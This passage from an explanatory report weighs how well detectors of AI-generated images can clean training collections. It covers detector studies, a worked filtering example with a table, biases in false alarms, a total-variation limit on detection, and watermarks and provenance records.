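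Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures largely to dense text, because accuracy fell as the amount of text rose. One detector correctly classified 89% of the pictures with the least text and 48% of those with the most. But it caught only 10% of generated pictures overall, and only 26% in a separate test on natural scenes without text. It could hardly have reached 89% unless most of the pictures with the least text were real. The decline may therefore be due as much to the mix of real and generated pictures as to the text.

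Detectors work much better when they are also trained on pictures from the web. Konstantinidou and colleagues tested four detectors on 10,000 pictures from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. When the detectors had trained only on laboratory data, their AUCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.84. After the researchers added 1.2 million web pictures to the training set, half of them generated, the range was 0.78 to 0.98. The real test pictures came from verified accounts and the generated ones from accounts devoted to AI pictures, so differences in subject or style may have made the task easier than it would be in a developer's crawl, where real and generated pictures would be more thoroughly mixed.

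Xia and colleagues collected both kinds from the same sites to avoid this problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 67% accuracy on their tests, and only 51% on the test in which a generator had filled in or extended part of a picture. It is also unclear whether a developer should remove such pictures, since most of a retouched photograph may still be real.

### Cleaning a million pictures

Suppose a collection holds a million pictures, 200,000 of them generated. A detector catches 80% of the generated pictures and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones, which would be a good result on current web pictures.

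1. The detector removes 160,000 generated pictures and leaves 40,000.
2. It also removes 40,000 of the 800,000 real pictures and leaves 760,000.
3. The cleaned collection has 800,000 pictures, 5% of them generated.

A fifth of the pictures the developer discarded were real. Filtering multiplies the odds that a picture is generated by the ratio of the acceptance rates for generated and real pictures, here 0.20/0.95 or about 0.21, as with the verifiers in the theory of filtering. Running the same detector again removes nothing more, because every remaining picture gets the same score. A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

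The next table varies the example, always starting from a million pictures.

| Generated at the start | Caught | Real pictures wrongly flagged | Generated after cleaning | Real pictures lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 5.0% | 40,000 |
| 2% | 80% | 5% | 0.4% | 49,000 |
| 20% | 35% | 1% | 14.1% | 8,000 |
| 20% | 50% | 40% | 17.2% | 320,000 |

In the second row, the developer loses three real pictures for every generated one removed, which may not be worth it. The third row represents a cautious threshold. One of the detectors that Gushchin and colleagues retrained caught only 35% of one generator's pictures at the usual threshold, despite an AUC of about 0.92. The detector in the last row has an AUC of 0.55, like the best existing detector on Gushchin and colleagues' hardest processed pictures. It discards 40% of the real data and barely changes the mix of real and generated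 pictures.

Whether generated pictures are worth removing also depends on how much harm they would do. In the simple model of a loop with fresh data and a sampling bias of λ = 0.7, reducing the generated share from 20% to 5% raises the surviving variance from 93% to 98%. That gain could disappear if the real pictures the detector wrongly flagged were mainly of rare kinds.

### Which real pictures a detector discards

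Detectors wrongly flag some kinds of real pictures more often than others. Gushchin and colleagues found fewer false alarms on pictures that contained more faces, so filtering would tend to remove real pictures of landscapes, objects and animals more often than pictures of groups of people. Processing also raised the number of false alarms, so a photograph that people have copied and edited many times is more likely to be wrongly flagged than a fresh one.

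Only weak evidence suggests that detectors disproportionately discard unusual pictures. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) describes real pictures that a detector often mistook for generated ones as simple, visually incoherent, or showing unusual facial features. These are impressions from a few examples, and the detector was five years old and trained only on GAN pictures. If the pattern holds more widely, filtering would make rare kinds of pictures rarer. For example, if a detector flagged half of all real pictures of people with facial differences but 5% of other real pictures, removing the flagged pictures once would cut the first group's share of the real data by almost half. A developer can check for this beforehand by running the detector on photographs from before 2022 and comparing false alarm rates across subjects.

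### What happens as generators improve

In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) prove that if a generator reproduces the distribution of real pictures exactly, no detector can do better than always guessing the more common source, because both sources are equally likely to produce any given picture. If 20% of the pictures were generated, calling every picture real would be right 80% of the time but would remove none of the generated ones.

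The limit applies gradually. For any detector that looks at one picture at a time,

t − f ≤ TV,

where t is the share of generated pictures that it catches, f is the share of real ones that it wrongly flags, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated distributions give to the same set of pictures. The detector in the first cleaning example needs a TV of at least 0.75. If generators improved until TV was 0.1, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of real pictures could catch at most 15% of generated ones. Cleaning would then reduce the generated share from 20% to only 18%.

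Current generators seem far from this limit. Aczel and colleagues trained a diffusion model on each of 19 sets of small pictures, and in most cases a large network trained on the model's output could detect that output almost perfectly. Detection was hardest for very simple pictures, which the generator copied nearly without error. Most detectors were also less accurate on very diverse pictures, where the variety of the real pictures hid the generator's mistakes. Detectors in the other studies also improved greatly after retraining, which suggests that their earlier failures came mostly from unsuitable training data rather than a lack of traces.

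Generated pictures can make a collection less varied even when a detector misses most of them. By the same proof, they would leave the mix unchanged if their distribution were identical to the real one, because adding them would be like adding more real pictures from the same source. But a failure to detect individual pictures doesn't show that the distributions are identical. Suppose a generator draws flawless pictures of the more common kinds of subject, which make up half of the real distribution, and never draws the other half. A generated picture is then no different from a real picture of the same subject. A detector could only flag common subjects, and at a false-alarm rate of 5% it would catch at most 10% of the generated pictures. Yet if a fifth of a collection came from this generator, the share of the less common subjects would fall from 50% to 40%. Compression also hides the traces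 of a generator without making its pictures any more varied.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A generator can also mark its own output with a watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels that people don't notice but a program can find. Because the developer chooses the pattern, the program can look for it without guessing which flaws a new generator will have. This works only for generators that add a watermark, and even in 2022 some popular software for Stable Diffusion let users switch it off. Dolezal and colleagues also consider text watermarks easy to evade. A watermarked picture isn't always generated, since photographers can add invisible watermarks to protect their work. Gushchin and colleagues warn that these watermarks could make ordinary detectors flag real photographs as generated.

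Provenance records identify real material rather than generated material. Under standards such as C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. Dolezal and colleagues think that verifying human origin this way may prove more reliable than detecting AI text afterwards. But older photographs have no such record, and a screenshot of a new one doesn't carry it over. A developer who accepted only signed pictures for training would have to discard most existing photographs.

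A file's collection date is a cruder record, but many archives already have it. Visokay and colleagues treat web pages saved before 2022 as almost free of AI text and use them to measure their detectors' false alarms. The older collections that leading companies already hold therefore need little filtering for AI text, but they don't cover later years.
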